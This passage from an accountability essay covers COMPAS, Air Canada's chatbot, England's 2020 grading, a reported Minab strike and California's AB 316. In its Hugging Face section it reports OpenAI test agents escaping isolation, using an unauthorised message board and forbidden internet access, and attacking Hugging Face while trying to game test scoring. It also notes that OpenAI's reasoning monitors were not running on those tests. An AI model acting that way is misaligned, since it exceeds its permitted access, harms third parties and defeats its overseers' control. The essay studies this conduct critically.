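Even if Northpointe was right about the statistics, its argument leaves out the fact that somebody had to decide whether it matters more that a rating means the same thing for both groups, or that people who will not reoffend run the same risk of a bad rating in both groups. Northpointe said the errors ProPublica had counted were of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency". A judge deciding how far to trust a rating might agree, but a defendant who is not going to reoffend has more reason to care about the chance of being wrongly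 rated. Bovens asks to whom an actor is accountable, and in this case Northpointe was answering to its customers.

### Errors that nobody could avoid

Part of what Northpointe said was true, which makes excuses of this kind hard to dismiss. Some error is unavoidable, and a developer who says so may be honest. Cooper and colleagues concede that even the best models make mistakes. They also accept that perfect accuracy usually makes experts suspicious, because the model has probably fitted its training examples too closely and will do badly on new ones. Doctors make mistakes too, so a hospital could not refuse to use everything that does.

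Research on engineering disasters gives this objection some support. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, point out that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification and everyone involved acts in good faith. If so, a developer can't show that a system was safe by showing that it met its specification. They also argue that people knew about the dangers before the famous disasters and organisations failed to act on them, so the disasters were not freak accidents.

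The invented tumour detector helps show when the excuse is honest and when it is evasive. Lowering the threshold only adds patients to those already flagged, so the 20 people whose cancers the detector misses at the lower threshold are among the 100 it misses at the original one. It is false to call the other 80 misses "unavoidable", because the lower threshold would have caught those cancers. The hospital may still have had a good reason for its choice, such as sparing 400 healthy people an operation, and if it gives that reason, it is answering for the decision. For the 20 missed at both thresholds, perhaps nobody did anything wrong.

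Cooper and colleagues also give an example of how these barriers can be overcome. Researchers who found that models discriminated against some groups mostly traced the problem to biased or unbalanced training data and developed training methods to correct for it, when they could have called it a bug or an inherent feature of machine learning. People now expect developers to look for discrimination and reduce it. New York City's Local Law 144 puts a similar expectation into law by subjecting employers that use AI decision-making tools in hiring to annual bias audits. It was the first law to require such audits of commercial systems, according to Data & Society's *Beyond the Hype*.

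This is good evidence that a profession can stop treating a kind of error as inevitable, but weaker evidence that anyone has become more accountable. "The data was biased" can also be an excuse, since somebody chose the data and what to predict from it. Kroll and colleagues describe an American healthcare model that used the cost of patients' care to estimate how ill they were. Black patients spent less on care than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers had worried about bias but did not see that this choice would cause it. Testing the model alone may not reveal such a problem, and Kroll and colleagues argue that good results on fairness benchmarks are necessary but don't establish that a system is safe in use. Northpointe defended itself with a measure of fairness. The field has given courts and regulators better standards for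 judging developers, but they still have to demand answers from those developers.

### Blaming the nearest person

Companies can also protect themselves by blaming a person. Cooper and colleagues call this treating "the human user as scapegoat". A manufacturer claims that someone misused its product, when the real problem was a confusing interface or misleading information about how to use it. Their example is accidents involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance feature. A driver who stops watching the road may well be at fault, but that doesn't excuse a company that gave drivers the wrong idea of what the car could do.

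The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a person who had little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company behind it. The operator in Tyler who pressed the key to proceed would have been easy to blame in this way, although she had no way of knowing what the Therac-25 was doing.

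Many workers now have to answer for decisions that an AI system made. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers, six in healthcare, five in finance and five in management. The doctors could overrule their systems, and one radiologist said, "We make the final call". The bank workers could do little more than pass on the system's loan decisions. One said, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." Another had two customers in very similar situations, one approved and one rejected, and could only apologise. Some had seen rejections based on bankruptcies that followed medical-insurance problems or natural disasters, but had little chance to enter that information.

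Lee and colleagues call this accountability-authority asymmetry, meaning that a worker must still answer for a decision after the authority to make it has moved to the system. Authority can also move less openly. A recruiting director could reject the AI's recommendation but would have to defend doing so to the team, whereas nobody had to defend following it. Sixteen interviews can't show how common these situations are. They do suggest that blaming the nearest person is fair only if that person could realistically have changed the outcome, as the radiologist could and the bank workers mostly could not.

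People seem to apply a similar test to themselves. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 participants supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI system offered them six, four, two or only one possible action, and in the last emergency the drone crashed whatever they did. Participants with one option felt less responsible for the crash than the others did, but they did not hold the developer more responsible. Those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six.

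In experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues, participants tended to assume that a human working with an AI system had been free to choose. Outsiders might well make the same assumption, and a company could exploit it. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to leave the human a token choice, which would make the person seem responsible without giving them real control.

Some workers hide the machine's role in a decision. Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026) describes a large German bank where researchers followed loan officers from 2019 to 2025. An AI system decided every loan application, and the officers could not override it but had to justify its decisions to customers. The system gave them a few bullet points of explanation, which often made little sense to them. For example, it might cite an "unstable financial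 situation" when rejecting a customer with a steady income and no open loans. The officers worried that admitting their confusion would make them look less expert, so they gave customers familiar reasons, such as a weak credit history or stricter income limits because of inflation, even when these had nothing to do with the system's decision. Customers noticed that the reasons didn't fit their finances, and some moved to another bank.

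If an officer had said "the computer rejected you, and I can't explain why," the officer would have sounded just like Nissenbaum's bank clerk. But the statement would have been true, and the customer could then have asked to speak to whoever at the bank decided to use the system.

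## Four cases in which an algorithm was blamed, and a law against the excuse

That customer would still need someone at the bank who had to answer. In August 2020, school-leavers in England had a similar complaint about a computed decision, and they could take it to their government.

### England's exam grades

The government had cancelled that summer's exams because of Covid-19. Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, directed Ofqual, the exam regulator, to keep the spread of grades close to that of earlier years. Schools submitted the grade they thought each pupil would have got and ranked their pupils in each subject. Ofqual's model did not use the teachers' grades except for small classes. It calculated how many of each grade a school should receive, largely from the school's recent results, and assigned them in rank order. An outstanding pupil could miss a top grade because earlier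 pupils at the school had rarely got one.

On 13 August, about 39% of grades for A-levels, the exams that decide university places, came out lower than the teachers' grades. After four days of protests, the government and Ofqual dropped the model and gave pupils the teachers' grade wherever it was higher. On 26 August the prime minister, Boris Johnson, told pupils at a school in Leicestershire that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades.

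The algorithm that Johnson called a mutant did what Ofqual designed it to do, which was to carry out Williamson's instruction. That instruction was defensible. Once the teachers' grades counted, the share of A and A* grades rose from about 25% in 2019 to about 38%, so anyone who wanted a 2020 grade to mean the same as a 2019 grade had to lower many of the teachers' grades. Johnson could have made that argument. Instead he blamed the algorithm and left out the decision behind it, which was what pupils most needed him to explain.

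On 2 September, Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, told the House of Commons Education Committee that Ofqual had advised holding socially distanced exams and that Williamson had decided on calculated grades instead. By then Ofqual's chief regulator had resigned and the education department's top civil servant had lost his job, but Williamson stayed in office for another year. *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (Office for Statistics Regulation, 2021) found that the regulators had worked with integrity in the time they had, but that public confidence depended on much more than a model's technical design.

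### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known example of a company blaming its computer comes from *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. The airline may never have said what people remember it saying.

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the date of the ticket. Its answer linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for the refund within days. Air Canada refused. In February 2023 one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem in order to update the chatbot,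 but Air Canada still did not pay the refund.

The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that Air Canada "in effect" suggested the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Many accounts wrongly attribute those words to the airline. According to the decision, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from any of its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. This argument is even bolder, since it would also excuse the airline for whatever its human staff tell customers. But it is closer to Nissenbaum's barrier of ownership without liability than to scapegoating. Air Canada also relied on the terms of its tariff, but failed to give the tribunal a copy of them.

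Rivers called the submission "remarkable" and held that the chatbot was part of the website, for which the airline was responsible. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Rivers ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

Air Canada had to pay, but it had to explain very little. It gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it was using, so the decision doesn't show who wrote or approved the answer, or whether anyone had compared it with the bereavement page. The tribunal was unlikely to find this out in a dispute over a few hundred dollars that it decided without a hearing.

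### The strike on a school in Minab

The deadliest of the four cases has the fewest established facts. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

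Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports Palantir's statement that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so the cause remains unconfirmed.

Even if the press reports are right, the software isn't solely to blame. People have to keep intelligence up to date, people received the warnings, and commanders decide how far to trust a system. Palantir's denial could also be true without settling much, because a program can work as designed on old data. It would matter a good deal if the software had presented old data as current, but outsiders can't tell whether it did.

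Maven reportedly ran Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision. It also reported that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. A thousand targets in a day is more than 40 an hour. Whether the person who approved the Minab target made a real decision or was a moral crumple zone depends on how many people were reviewing targets and how much they could check. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, the public has only officials' remarks to the press and a company's denial.

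### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI has published far more about its own case. In July 2026 it was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The tests used AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, and each agent was supposed to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Many of the agents had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they looked for ways to cheat. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored.

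OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) refers to "dangerous actions that no human directed". Some news outlets used stronger wording. Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes a headline from the broadcaster ABC7 in which OpenAI says its technology "acted on its own". Such statements would be scapegoating if OpenAI had said nothing more, but its August account also lists what its own people did and failed to do.

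OpenAI ran the tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to see what the models could do. It already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but nobody was running them on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team had noticed agents using a message board and getting forbidden internet access. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the people who handled it did not realise how significant the message board was. They closed some of the gaps, and the tests resumed. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 (22%) were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board during the attack.

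OpenAI concedes that the incident "should never have occurred" and that weaknesses in its response contributed to it, so it did not simply blame the agents. The statement that no human directed them is probably true, and other developers need to know it. But it describes how the harm happened and has no bearing on whether anyone at OpenAI was careless.

Several groups have put that question to the company, with different powers to get an answer. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, journalists asked its president, Greg Brockman, about it. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that he "dodged" their questions, saying that the company was still investigating. Fifteen states then demanded transparency, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

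METR got much closer. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and received over a thousand transcripts of the agents' work. OpenAI set the dates they would cover and could remove non-public information, although METR reports that it removed nothing important beyond what the report notes. The investigators took no payment and stand by their conclusions, but they admit they worried that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. They examined the agents' behaviour but not OpenAI's own investigation process, so their report is good evidence about what the agents did but can't settle who at OpenAI should have acted sooner. METR also had no power to penalise anyone, which Bovens considers essential in a forum.

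California has that power if it wins. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 occasions when agents escaped the company's control in tests, but had told the public about only 27.

The complaint is about the company's conduct, alleging that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary" to protect the public (AFP, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) and that it misled people about its safety practices. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). The state wants court orders to change how OpenAI works, any profits from the alleged violations, and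 $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of California's Unfair Competition Law.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. Other labs may well have the same problem, which is a reason to regulate all of them, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI's monitors were not running. The court has yet to rule on these allegations.

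Criminal law may be less help. The security expert Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow News that hacking a website is an offence only if a person does it knowingly. If nobody at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing, there may have been a serious break-in but no human who committed a crime. This is a narrow, legal version of Matthias's responsibility gap. A civil claim that people were careless would still be possible.

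### California's law against the excuse

California had already ruled out one defence in such civil claims. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed a plaintiff from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law defines AI broadly enough to cover a search engine as well as the most advanced models.

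A defendant can still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it, and how far other people or organisations were at fault. If a company's AI agent deletes a customer's records, for example, the company can't defend itself by saying that the agent acted on its own, but it can try to show that the records were already corrupted, that no careful developer would have expected the deletion, or that the customer had ignored instructions about which files to let the agent touch.

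Lawmakers seem to have spelled out these surviving defences in answer to the bill's opponents. TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts might read the bill as excluding any evidence about an AI system, including evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The California Senate Judiciary Committee replied in its June analysis, *AB 316* (2025), that the bill excluded only the claim that AI had caused the harm on its own. Plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their case, and defendants could still rebut it. The analysis describes no clause that protects other defences, but the final law has one, and it names the same three subjects as the objection.

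TechNet had also argued that the bill risked imposing strict liability. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) answered that the bill did not change the basis for liability and removed only a "theoretical defense" that apparently nobody had used in California and that would probably fail anyway. This is a good answer to TechNet, but it makes the law seem almost unnecessary. The sponsors' best reply was that they did not want injured people to wait through decades of litigation for courts to confirm something obvious.

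The Senate committee likewise knew of no defendant who had won with this defence, and by early December 2026 no published ruling appeared to have applied the new law. The committee's one example of an attempt was Air Canada, which lost without any such law. The committee quoted a BBC article that attributed the words "separate legal entity" to the airline. Air Canada actually argued that it was not liable for what any of its representatives told customers. That argument did not rely on autonomy, so AB 316 might not have excluded it.

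A bigger weakness is that "the AI acted on its own" is nearly the same argument as "nobody could have foreseen what the AI would do", and a competent lawyer would probably choose the second. An earlier committee analysis, which the Assembly committee quotes, predicted that defendants would argue that an AI system had acted unforeseeably, and said the bill was meant to block that argument. But the final text lets defendants present evidence on whether the AI's actions were foreseeable.

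The legislature was probably right to allow it. Whether a careful person could have foreseen a harm is relevant to fault, while an AI system's autonomy describes only how the harm happened. AB 316 therefore stops defendants from making the mistake about the bullet, but lets them argue that they took proper care. The law will help victims least when a system does something that was truly unpredictable. Defendants can also shift the blame to other people. In the mock-juror study by Nguyen and colleagues, some jurors who could no longer blame the AI shifted part of its share of the blame to the victim or the user, and the new law doesn't stop lawyers from encouraging that.

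The law may not matter much in California's case against OpenAI. It covers harm "to the plaintiff", here the state, and Bonta's claims concern the company's own decisions and statements. The two sides are more likely to argue about whether the attack was foreseeable. The warning signs from late May will be important to that argument.

### What Nissenbaum proposed instead

Nissenbaum's 1994 remedies would have changed more. She wanted a standard of care, an explicit set of practices for building reliable software that people could use to judge whether a failure was somebody's fault. She also wanted strict liability for producers of defective software. Cooper and colleagues endorsed both in 2022. For machine learning, they suggest standards and audits at each stage of building a system, because one audit at the end may not show where a problem began. They call strict liability "sound policy"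 when it falls on whoever is best placed to prevent the harm, since otherwise victims bear the losses from what looks like bad luck.

The three approaches differ mainly in what an injured person has to prove:

| Approach | What the injured person must prove | What the company can still argue |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence, with AB 316 | The company was careless, and this caused the harm | It took reasonable care, or nobody could have foreseen the harm |
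| Negligence, with an agreed standard of care | The company fell short of the standard, and this caused the harm | It met the standard |
| Strict liability for defective products | The product was defective, and this caused the harm | There was no defect, or something else caused the harm |

AB 316 does not change the plaintiff's burden of proof, which is heavy when the evidence consists of a company's private records and a model that even specialists struggle to explain. Chamber of Progress, another industry group that opposed the bill, complained that it restricted what defendants may say without first addressing when plaintiffs can sue. The group was arguing for delay, but its description is fair. TechNet was warning against something close to what Nissenbaum had recommended three decades earlier.

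A standard of care may be starting to form without legislation. OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' reasoning whenever it trains or tests models that exceed a certain capability and have access to tools. If other developers adopt the same rule, a company that tests such a model without monitors will find it much harder to claim it took reasonable care. Cooper and colleagues caution that standards alone do not guarantee accountability, and a standard that companies write for themselves could easily be too low.

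Some US senators from both parties want to go further. They have pushed for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI models when people misuse the models or agents go rogue, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

Strict liability would most help people harmed by a system that behaved unpredictably, because they would not have to show that anyone could have foreseen the behavior. But it weakens accountability, because victims have less need to ask how the company built and tested its system. Victims who have to prove carelessness must ask, and a court can order the company to answer. Even then, a settlement can end the questions early, as one did before the Therac-25's programmer could testify.
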